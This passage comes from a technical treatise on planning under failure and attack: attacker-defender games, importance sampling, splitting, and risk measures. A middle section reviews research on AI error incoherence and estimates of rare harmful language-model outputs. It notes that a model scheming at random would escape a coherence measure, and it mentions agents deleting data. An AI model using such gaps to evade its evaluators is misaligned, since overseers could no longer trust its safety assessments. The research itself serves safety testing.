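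Ezell and his co-authors' position still has some merit. A defender who knows that the attacker can research B can calculate that he will choose A with probability 0.4, and then use expected value to make the right decision. If she is unsure whether he can research B or nothing at all, she can put a probability on that too. Defending only against B is better if she thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that he can't do useful research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but object to replacing such a model with a single probability based on the defender's own information. The remaining dispute is whether she has any sound basis for judging if the chance is above 37.5%.

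Another of their examples shows that strengthening defences against the type of attack with the higher past success rate can help attackers. Attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11% of the time, but elite attackers mostly used A and ordinary ones mostly used B. Among elite attackers, A succeeded 50% of the time and B 91%. Among ordinary attackers, A succeeded 5% of the time and B 10%. If better defences against A push both groups towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

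Brown and Cox write that no analogous limitation applies to natural hazards or engineered systems. They are right about estimates that change the attacker's behaviour, but failure totals can mislead even without an attacker. If a company sends its strongest pumps to the harshest sites, its records may show the strong pumps failing more often, and a manager who trusts the totals will buy the weak ones. To estimate a failure law, a planner therefore needs to know how people used the parts as well as how often the parts failed.

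### Preparing for attacks and disasters together

Most defenders face both kinds of risk with one budget. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who divides her spending between the two. Protection against a disaster only lowers the probability that it does damage, while protection against an attack also raises or lowers the attacker's effort.

In one example, an attacker who puts effort a into attacking a defence d does damage with probability a/(10(a + d + 1)). He loses 1 per unit of effort and gains u if he succeeds. If u is between 10 and 40, any extra defence reduces his effort. If u is above 40, he tries harder to make up for extra defence until d reaches u/40 − 1, after which extra defence reduces his effort.

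At u = 500, for instance, the attacker makes an effort of 6.1 against an undefended target, which gives a damage probability of 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker raises his effort to 12.5 and the probability falls to 5.0%. A planner who treated the attacker like a hurricane, whose strength doesn't depend on the defences, would have assumed that the effort stayed at 6.1 and expected a probability of 3.3%.

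Zhuang and Bier also find that the defender should generally announce her defences, because this may deter the attacker. Suppose u is 25 and she loses 500 if he succeeds. If neither sees the other's choice, she spends 1.27, he still makes a small effort, and her total expected cost is 3.65. If she openly spends 1.5, he no longer gains by attacking, and her total cost is 1.5. The opposite was true of the two-part machine, where the controller did better by hiding her choice. The machine's saboteur gains whatever she loses and spends nothing on his attacks, so she cannot deter him. A planner who models every attacker as a zero-sum opponent will therefore miss the chance to deter one.

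With several targets, an attacker can move to a less protected one. Zhuang and Bier describe a defender with one target who spends only on protection against attack. When they add a second target that the attacker values much more, the attacker switches to it, and the defender protects the first only against natural disasters. They conclude that hardening many targets against attack tends to be less cost-effective than preparing for disasters, and that the Department of Homeland Security's emphasis on terrorism may have been misplaced. They intend the model to give qualitative insight, because its parameters are hard to estimate.

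### When an AI system's own errors are the failure

An AI model can fail even if no part breaks and nobody attacks it, because some of its answers are wrong. These errors may vary at random from one attempt to the next, or the model may make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure which kind dominates. They usually run a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

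error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if every mistake is random.

Two models that each answer 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly can differ in error-incoherence. If the first always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, with the same wrong answer each time, its error-incoherence is 0. If the second gives the correct answer to every question 70% of the time and each of three wrong answers 10% of the time, its variance measured by squared distance is 0.48 and its total error is 0.60, so its error-incoherence is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. Hägele and colleagues use a different distance between probability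 distributions for their main multiple-choice results, but they report that squared distance gives similar patterns.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

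On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

The distinction matters for protection because averaging the answers from E attempts divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. Averaging 32 attempts would cut the second model's error from 0.60 to 0.135 but would not reduce the first model's. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. An attacker who can keep retrying can also exploit random errors.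 If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, he has a 63% chance of getting at least one in a hundred attempts.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that if the training objective is badly specified, bias would become the dominant source of error as models improve.

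Critics accept much of the data but dispute this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, points out that error-incoherence is a share and doesn't measure the size of the error, so a model that hardly ever errs can score as highly incoherent and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments underdetermine the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms, each needing its own fix. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the method needs a known correct answer, which is often missing in the open-ended settings that regulators care about.

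In the comments on RobertM's post, replies written on behalf of the paper's authors concede that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially in the accompanying blog post, which the authors revised. The replies defend the measure, arguing that a model that schemed against its users would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome the users did not want.

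That is true only of a schemer that behaves the same way every time. The best saboteur of the two-part machine breaks A in a random 24% of periods. If a model took one particular harmful action in a random 24% of its runs and behaved well in the rest, its error-incoherence by squared distance would be 0.76. A high score therefore can't rule out a randomising opponent, just as a record of faults couldn't reveal the saboteur.

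Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, question the trend with model size, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' raw data. They also argue that varied answers need not mean incoherence, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the answers.

To reduce both effects, they wrote 175 short questions that are clear and either have high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and a second model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. Models that other researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible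 accounts of who it was.

Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that it proves frontier models coherent. Its questions are short and involve no tools or long sequences of actions, so it leaves Hägele and colleagues' finding about long tasks largely untested.

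## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The worst failures are often missing from the records. A planner who wants to include one in a Markov decision process still needs its probability, but tests without failures give only an upper limit on it.

If a system fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, it gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is about 5% when p = 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

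A thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million runs. To show that a self-driving car causes less than one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive it 300 million miles without a death, and start again whenever it changed the software in a way that might affect safety. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the failures are random, because a saboteur could wait until the tests are over to cause a failure.

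### Importance sampling

If the planner knows how often the parts fail, she can simulate the system instead of waiting for it to break. Suppose it has twenty components, each of which is down with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and the system fails if five or more are down. The exact probability of this is 1.37 in a million. A planner who didn't know the formula could simulate the system N times and count the failures. The standard error of her estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, would be

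√((1 − p)/(Np)).

Getting this down to 10% takes about a hundred failures, and so about 73 million runs.

Importance sampling simulates the system under a different probability distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. Let f(x) be the probability of outcome x under the true distribution and g(x) its probability under the new one. Each failing run counts as f(x)/g(x) failures. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure, which makes the estimated failure probability right on average.

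If the planner draws faults with probability 0.25 instead of 0.01, a run with k components down has the weight

(0.01/0.25)^k × (0.99/0.75)^(20 − k).

The system now fails in 59% of runs, and a failure with exactly five components down counts as 6.6 millionths of a failure. About 370 runs are enough to reduce the error to 10%. The next table shows the results for other choices.

| Fault probability used in the simulation | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for a 10% error |
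|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true law) | 1.4 in a million | 73 million |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 370 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | nearly all | 10 trillion |

At 0.9, the simulated failures are unlike most real ones. A typical run has about eighteen components down, while 97% of real failures have exactly five down. A thousand runs would usually put the failure probability below one in 10^17, which is far too low, but the error would be hard to notice because nearly every run ends in a failure.

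*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this as failures become rarer. The estimate converges to the truth only if the weight of a failure drawn from the true law, divided by the true failure probability, becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. For a typical failure in the example, this ratio is 4.8 when the planner simulates at 0.25, 730,000 when she uses the true law, and about 100 billion when she simulates at 0.9.

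A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the true distribution. If that share is a tenth, no run's weight can exceed ten, and the planner never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain simulation would.

No sampling method can correct a wrong input. If the components fail with probability 0.011 rather than 0.01, the system's failure probability is 2.18 in a million, so a 10% error in the component rate becomes a 59% error in the result.

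### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that all twenty components share a power supply, which fails once in 10,000 runs and disables them all. The system's failure probability rises from 1.37 to about 101 in a million, a factor of 74. A planner who simulates only independent faults will never discover this increase. She can reduce her error to 1% with 37,000 reweighted runs, but she will be estimating the original 1.37 in a million instead of the actual 101.

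Records of single components hardly help to detect the shared power supply's effect. It raises each component's fault rate from 1% to 1.01%, and distinguishing these rates would take around four million observations of a component. Records of all the components together are much more useful. Under independence, twenty simultaneous faults have a probability of 1 in 10^40, so a single case is enough to rule out independence. But the planner needs about 30,000 periods of records for a 95% chance of seeing such a case.

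She could also treat the dependence between faults as uncertain and let an opponent choose it. Suppose he must keep each component's fault rate at 1%. On average, 0.2 components are then down, so five or more can be down at most 0.2/5 = 4% of the time. He reaches this limit by taking down five random components together 4% of the time. He could also arrange that no two components are ever down together, so the system never fails. The component rates alone are therefore compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 4%, and the figure of 1.37 in a million comes almost entirely from assuming independence.

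### The cross-entropy method

In the example, 0.25 was easy to guess because five of twenty components is a quarter. For a complicated system, the planner can use the cross-entropy method to look for a good simulation law. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes the method as a series of increasingly rare intermediate failures. The planner simulates the system, picks out the runs that came closest to failing, and fits a new law to those runs, weighting them to correct for the law that produced them. She then simulates under the new law and repeats the procedure until enough runs fail.

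For the twenty components, closeness to failure is measured by the number of components down. If the planner keeps roughly the worst tenth of runs each time and her samples are large, the fault probability she uses in the simulation rises from 0.01 to 0.055, then to 0.10, 0.20 and finally 0.25.

The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. If the simulator reported only whether the system had failed, the first thousand runs would almost certainly contain no failures, and there would be nothing to fit. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem.

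They also show that a law can fit the failures very well and still be useless for estimating how often they happen. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 4. The bell curve that best fits the failures has a mean of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.05. Far above 4, this curve falls so much faster than the true law that the weights grow without limit. The estimate then has infinite variance, so an occasional enormous weight can distort the average even after many runs. Lorek and colleagues prove that the variance is finite if every bell curve in the fitted mixture is broad enough, which in one dimension means having more than half the variance of the true law. They add that finite variance does not guarantee a good estimate from a fixed number of runs.

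If a system can fail in several different ways, the fitted distribution may also cover only some of them. Gao and Karniadakis start with about twenty fitted distributions, remove redundant ones as they go, and add a heavy-tailed distribution that keeps producing unusual runs. They gradually reduce its share as the search approaches the failures.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated F-16 fighter diving towards the ground from 950 feet while an automatic system tried to level the wings and pull up. The roll and pitch sensors drifted at random, and the aircraft failed if it hit the ground or stalled. Each simulated flight involved 202 random quantities.

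Fitting is difficult in that many dimensions. A bell curve in 202 dimensions has 20,503 separate variances and covariances, and each round of the method fitted a mixture of eight such curves to the worst 2,000 of 10,000 simulated flights. Kruse and colleagues instead let each curve vary freely in only a few directions, reasoning that there are usually far fewer ways to fail than disturbances. They compared the two kinds of mixture on five test problems, using the cross-entropy method and a related one. In every problem, the restricted mixtures gave the estimate closest to a reference value from plain simulation.

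### Splitting

Splitting writes the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities, one for each step on the way to it, without fitting a law. For the twenty components, the chance that at least one is down is 18%. Given that, the chance that at least two are down is 9.3%. The corresponding chances for at least three, four and five are 6.0%, 4.2% and 3.2%. The product of all five probabilities is the chance that at least five components are down, 1.37 in a million.

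The planner can estimate each of these with ordinary simulation if she can produce runs that have already reached a given step. In subset simulation, a version that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, she takes a run that reached the step, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the change if the run still reaches the step. If the resulting runs were independent, about 41,000 would be enough for a 10% error. But they resemble the runs they came from, so she needs more.

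Splitting works badly when a failure can happen without passing through the intermediate steps. Suppose the planner adds the shared power supply to her model, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each run, and uses a thousand runs per step. A run with three components down is no closer to a power failure than a run with none. About 60% of the time, the supply will not fail in any of the 5,000 runs, and the planner will get roughly the old figure of 1.4 in a million, even though her model includes the common cause.

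### Searching for the most likely failure

An engineer may want to know how a system fails more than how often. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing in 2015 to find how aircraft collision avoidance systems fail. In this method, a learning program, called the adversary, controls the disturbances. It gets a large reward for causing a failure, plus the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. This logarithm is very negative for improbable disturbances, so the adversary learns to cause a failure by the most probable route it can find.

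This adversary is milder than a worst-case opponent because it is penalized for unlikely moves. In the example with twenty components, the penalty for taking one down rather than leaving it alone is ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. The adversary therefore takes down exactly five, whereas an opponent with no penalty might as well take down all twenty.

A system's failure probability can be much higher than the probability of its most likely route to failure. The probability that five particular components are down and the other fifteen are working is 8.6 in 100 billion. The system's failure probability is about 16,000 times higher, because there are 15,504 ways to choose the five. For a second system that fails only if five specific components are down, the search would return the same kind of route with the same probability, although the first system fails nearly 14,000 times as often. A search that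 finds no failure is also weak evidence of safety, since the adversary may not have learned well enough.

The search can still help with estimation if someone keeps track of the weights. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, left them driving normally the rest of the time, and reweighted the resulting crashes by how likely the manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The estimates depend on the model of ordinary traffic, which supplies the probabilities in the weights.

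### Rare behaviour of language models

Companies that release language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on a few thousand prompts before millions of people use it. They also use red teaming, in which people or programs look for prompts that make the model misbehave. Like stress testing, red teaming finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. A model's answers vary at random, so even a prompt that it nearly always refuses may have some chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every prompt in a test set and use the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

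The prediction comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in growing samples and finds that, under fairly general conditions, their distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel form. They give a prompt with elicitation probability p the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

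Suppose the top 1% of prompts begin at an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by a third again whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

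Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 prompts and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to give harmful information. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

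The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually gives a fair idea of the risk, but it can also be far off.

The method also can't predict a kind of failure that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 98% of the time, and the scores of the other prompts contain no sign of it. A deployment with 100,000 prompts will include it 86% of the time. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which isn't true when an attacker learns from his failed attempts.

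Later work estimates such probabilities directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's answers to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. According to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain simulation for harmful answers with probabilities around one in 10,000. It also needs examples of the harmful behaviour.

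Yang and colleagues estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion without such examples. They retrain a copy of the model, rewarding it for moving towards the event and penalising it for departing from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is meant to prevent the problem that ruined the simulation with a fault probability of 0.9. A copy that has found one way of producing the event tends to keep using it and neglect the ways the original model would have used. The training program measures how unequal the weights become and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

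The reward doesn't have to match the event exactly. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the copy for issuing a delete command. The copy would often issue the command without having the permissions, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A reward that left out one of the ways to delete data would be worse, because the copy might almost never try that way and the estimate would usually be too low.

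The experiments covered 319 events in two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, chosen because the answers could be checked. At each point in an ordinary text, the model gives a probability that the target word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, then averaging the totals over many texts, gives the chance that the word appears at all, even if it never does in the sample. Counting appearances instead would have taken about 100 billion texts to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

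GPT-2 Small uses some words in only one in 10 million to one in 100 million texts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). To estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, the method needed about 1,100 samples, while plain simulation needed 92 million. Even with the training of the copy included, the method took about 950 times less computation. Versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable improvement on these events.

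The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11. For combinations that occurred more often than about once in 12,000 texts, training the copy took more computation than it saved. Yang and colleagues cite the danger of agents that delete databases or leak data, but they did not test the method on agents, so how well it would work on a long series of actions is still unknown. They also acknowledge that the observed weights cannot prove that the copy has found every important way for the event to occur.

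These methods hold the prompt fixed and let the answers vary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead. It makes the model always choose its most likely next token, so that each prompt has a single answer, and uses subset simulation to search over prompts. Subset simulation makes small random changes, so it needs a space in which prompts can be close together. The method therefore draws a random point from a normal distribution in a few dimensions and uses a second language model to convert it into a string of tokens. It needs no access to the tested model beyond its answers.

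Eshra and colleagues applied their method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for prompts that lead to extremely long answers. On the open models they also looked for endless repetition. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate. However, the estimated probability applies to prompts from their artificial distribution, and it changed substantially when they used a different second model to construct the prompts. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under equal conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

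### Training on rare failures

A learning controller has the same difficulty as a tester. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 1 in 10,000 in each period, at a cost of 100,000, so the expected cost is 10 per period. If the controller trains for 1,000 periods, there is about a 90% chance that no breakdown will occur and it will not learn to avoid them. If a breakdown does occur, its estimate of the expected cost per period will be at least ten times the true value.

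When training in a simulator, the designer can make breakdowns more common and correct for it. If the simulated machine breaks down in a tenth of periods, breakdowns are a thousand times too frequent, so the learning rule counts the cost of each as 100 instead of 100,000. The average cost is still 10 per period, but the controller needs only about 900 periods to learn it to within 10%, compared with a million at the true rate.

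Without the correction, the controller would learn that breakdowns cost 10,000 per period. If working more slowly prevented breakdowns but cost 50 per period, the controller would slow down, even though breakdowns really cost only 10 per period. It would behave as if an opponent had raised the failure rate a thousandfold. That might be a reasonable precaution if nobody knew the true rate, but then the designer should choose it deliberately.

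In 2008, Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup proposed adjusting the rate of rare events during training according to how much they affect the value the controller is trying to learn. Another common technique, prioritised experience replay, stores past experiences and repeats the surprising ones more often, with a weight to correct for the repetition. It needs no change to the simulator, but it can only repeat failures that have already happened.

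The correction is simple when the controller learns from one period at a time, as in Q-learning. It becomes unstable when the controller learns from the total reward of a whole run, because the run's weight is the product of the weights for all its periods. If the designer only doubles a fault rate of 1%, the average squared weight still grows by about 0.5% per period, reaching 162 after 1,000 periods and about 10^22 after 10,000. By then, a few runs can dominate the estimate.

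In *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Chen (2025) encountered this problem when estimating the long-run probability that too many jobs pile up in a queueing network with two stations. The standard method simulates jobs arriving faster than the stations can handle them and weights each run by its entire path. But jobs can pile up along many different paths, some with enormous weights.

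Zhao and Chen instead weight each state by the ratio of its long-run frequency under the true law to its long-run frequency under the simulated one, so the weight doesn't depend on how the queue reached that state. These frequencies are usually unknown, so they train a neural network to estimate the ratio from simulated transitions, using a technique that reinforcement learning researchers developed to evaluate one policy with data from another. On their test network, the estimates had smaller mean squared errors than the standard method's and depended less on the choice of simulation law.

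## Criteria between the average and the worst case

A planner who has estimated every failure probability correctly must still decide how much the bad runs should count. Expected value weights each run by its probability, while minimax depends only on the worst run. Several criteria lie between these extremes, and each is a game against an opponent whose powers the planner has limited.

Let X be the total payoff of a run and P the law that the planner believes. The opponent replaces P with another law Q from a permitted set U, and the controller's score is

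min over Q in U of E_Q[X].

The score is the average payoff if U contains only P, and the worst payoff if U contains every law over the possible runs. A risk measure is a rule that turns a random payoff into a single score. It is coherent if higher payoffs never lower the score, a sure bonus of 1 raises it by 1, doubling all payoffs doubles it, and a mixture of two payoffs scores at least as much as the same mixture of their scores. Grand-Clément states the theorem that every coherent risk measure has the same form as the score defined by U. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula also looks the same, but their set represents ignorance of the law, whereas a controller who knows P exactly may still use a larger set to guard against bad luck.

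Suppose a fair coin decides which part of the two-part machine faults, and the controller always guards A. As before, this policy is worth 5 on average and 0 at worst. Any other policy earns the same per period but risks losing the machine. Guarding A is therefore best under every criterion that depends only on the distribution of payoffs and ranks higher payoffs above lower ones, although these criteria assign it different values.

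### Contamination

Under contamination, an opponent acts with probability e, and otherwise chance does. The score is

(1 − e) E_P[X] + e min X,

and U contains every law of the form (1 − e)P + eQ. Peter Huber used this model in 1964 to protect statistical estimates from a few bad measurements. On the machine, the opponent breaks B whenever it is his turn, so the controller earns 0.5(1 − e) per period and 5(1 − e) in total. That is 4.5 for e = 0.1.

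The result depends on what the opponent can do when he gets a turn. If he can also stop the machine outright, guarding A is worth only 2.37 at e = 0.1, because the machine then rarely lasts long. The score also depends on the worst outcome the planner thinks to include. Adding an accident with a loss of 1,000 lowers the score by 100 at e = 0.1, however unlikely the accident is.

### Exponential utility

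A second criterion lets the opponent choose any law but charges him for departing from P. Its usual formula doesn't mention an opponent:

ρ(X) = −(1/λ) log E_P[exp(−λX)].

The coefficient λ > 0 measures aversion to risk. When λ is small, the score is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. As λ grows, the score approaches the worst payoff.

The charge is based on relative entropy, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω)), where the sum runs over all possible runs ω. It is 0 if Q equals P and positive otherwise. The formula for ρ is equivalent to

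ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P) }.

To see why, let Z = E_P[exp(−λX)] and define a law Q\* that makes bad runs more likely, Q\*(ω) = P(ω) exp(−λX(ω))/Z. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives

KL(Q‖Q\*) = KL(Q‖P) + λE_Q[X] + log Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging,

E_Q[X] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/λ) log Z + (1/λ) KL(Q‖Q\*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q\*. The opponent therefore chooses Q\*, and the minimum is −(1/λ) log Z, which is ρ(X).

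For the machine with λ = 1, the periods are independent and the score is the sum of −log[(1 + exp(−0.9^t))/2] over all t, which is about 4.36. The opponent lowers the probability that A faults from 0.5 to 0.27 in the first period, but only to 0.47 in the twentieth, when the possible payoff is smaller. This reduces the average payoff to 3.74, and the opponent's charge is 0.62.

Exponential utility isn't coherent because λ depends on the units of the payoff. If every payoff on the machine doubled, the score would rise from 4.36 to 7.57 instead of doubling to 8.71. A planner who switches from dollars to cents has to divide λ by 100.

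### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of runs. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give two equivalent formulas:

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E_P[max(z − X, 0)] }

CVaR(X) = min of E_Q[X] over all laws Q with Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every run ω.

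In the second formula, the opponent can make any run up to 1/α times as likely, or twenty times for α = 5%. He does the most damage by raising the probabilities of the worst runs to this limit until they add up to one, which leaves only the worst 5%. At α = 1 he can change nothing, so CVaR is the average payoff, and it approaches the worst payoff as α approaches 0. Contamination instead limits how much he can lower probabilities, by at most a fraction e for each run.

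The machine's payoff has a standard deviation of 1.15, and a normal approximation puts its CVaR at 5% at about 2.6.

With other failure laws, CVaR can change the controller's choice. If A faults 20% of the time, guarding B earns 2.86 on average and guarding A earns 2.00. But if she guards B, she loses the machine in the first period 20% of the time, so her worst 20% of runs earn nothing. If she guards A, her worst 20% of runs earn about 0.8 on average, so CVaR at the 20% level favours guarding A.

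### Distributionally robust optimisation

In distributionally robust optimisation, the planner starts with the law P̂ observed in the data and plans for the worst law within a distance r of it:

min of E_Q[X] over all laws Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ r.

If d is relative entropy, this equals the largest value of ρ(X) − r/λ over all λ > 0, with ρ computed under P̂. The opponent now faces a limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty for it, and the best λ is the one at which an opponent facing the penalty would choose a distribution with relative entropy exactly r.

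In the machine example, A faulted in half of the 100 recorded periods, which gave a 95% range of 0.4 to 0.6 for its fault probability. If the planner limits the probability distribution for each period, r = 0.019 gives the same range, so guarding A is again worth 4.0. With only ten recorded periods, guarding A is worth 2.0.

The choice of distance matters most for failures missing from the data. Relative entropy becomes infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P̂ rules out, so this opponent can never use such an outcome. CVaR and exponential utility also ignore these outcomes, because they only multiply the probabilities in P̂, and any multiple of zero is zero. A planner whose records contain no explosion therefore gets no protection against one from any of these three methods. Contamination does cover an explosion, provided she lists it as possible. So does the Wasserstein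 distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another.

The table gives the value of always guarding A for two settings of each criterion.

| | Limit on the opponent | Milder setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Acts only with probability e | 4.5 (e = 0.1) | 2.5 (e = 0.5) |
| Exponential utility | Pays for departing from P | 4.4 (λ = 1) | 1.8 (λ = 10) |
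| CVaR | Can make a run at most 1/α times as likely | 4.1 (α = 50%) | 2.6 (α = 5%) |
| Distributionally robust | Must stay close to the records | 4.0 (100 records) | 2.0 (10 records) |

Similar numbers in the table can come from criteria that guard against different kinds of uncertainty. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separates uncertainty about the law, which more data would reduce, from the luck of a single run, which data cannot remove. Maximising expected value under the worst law guards only against the first, which makes sense for a policy that will run many times, because the luck averages out. CVaR under a known law covers only the luck of a single run. A controller with one machine and 100 records may want to guard against both. If A's fault probability could be as low as 0.4, her CVaR at 5% drops from about 2.6 to about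 1.7.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbances in control theory

Control engineers have used a similar range of criteria for decades. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises the average of a quadratic cost for a linear system subject to Gaussian (bell-shaped) random noise. H-infinity control minimises the largest possible ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance, without assuming a probability distribution for the disturbance.

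For example, let x be a drone's distance from its course, u the correction and w the effect of a gust of wind. The next distance is x + u + w, and the penalty for each period is x² + u². The controller corrects a fixed share K of the distance, so u = −Kx. If the gusts are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, K = 0.62 minimizes the average penalty, which is then 1.62 per period. The same share is best however strong the gusts are, as long as they remain random.

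A steady wind in one direction is much worse for this controller, raising the cost to 3.62 per period for each unit of squared disturbance. The H-infinity controller sets K = 1, so it corrects the whole distance at once and limits the cost to 2 per unit in any wind.

Risk-sensitive control connects the two. D. H. Jacobson proposed it in 1973, and it applies exponential utility to the quadratic cost. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) writes the objective for long runs of τ periods as

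(2g²/τ) log E[ exp( (total cost)/(2g²) ) ],

where a smaller g means more aversion to risk. By the argument for exponential utility, this amounts to a game in which the opponent pays for changing the noise. Shifting the mean of a gust by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, which becomes a charge of g²w². As g grows, gusts become too expensive for him and the controller approaches LQG.

| | Share corrected, K | Average cost with random gusts | Cost with the most harmful wind |
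|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Risk-sensitive, g² = 4 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| H-infinity | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

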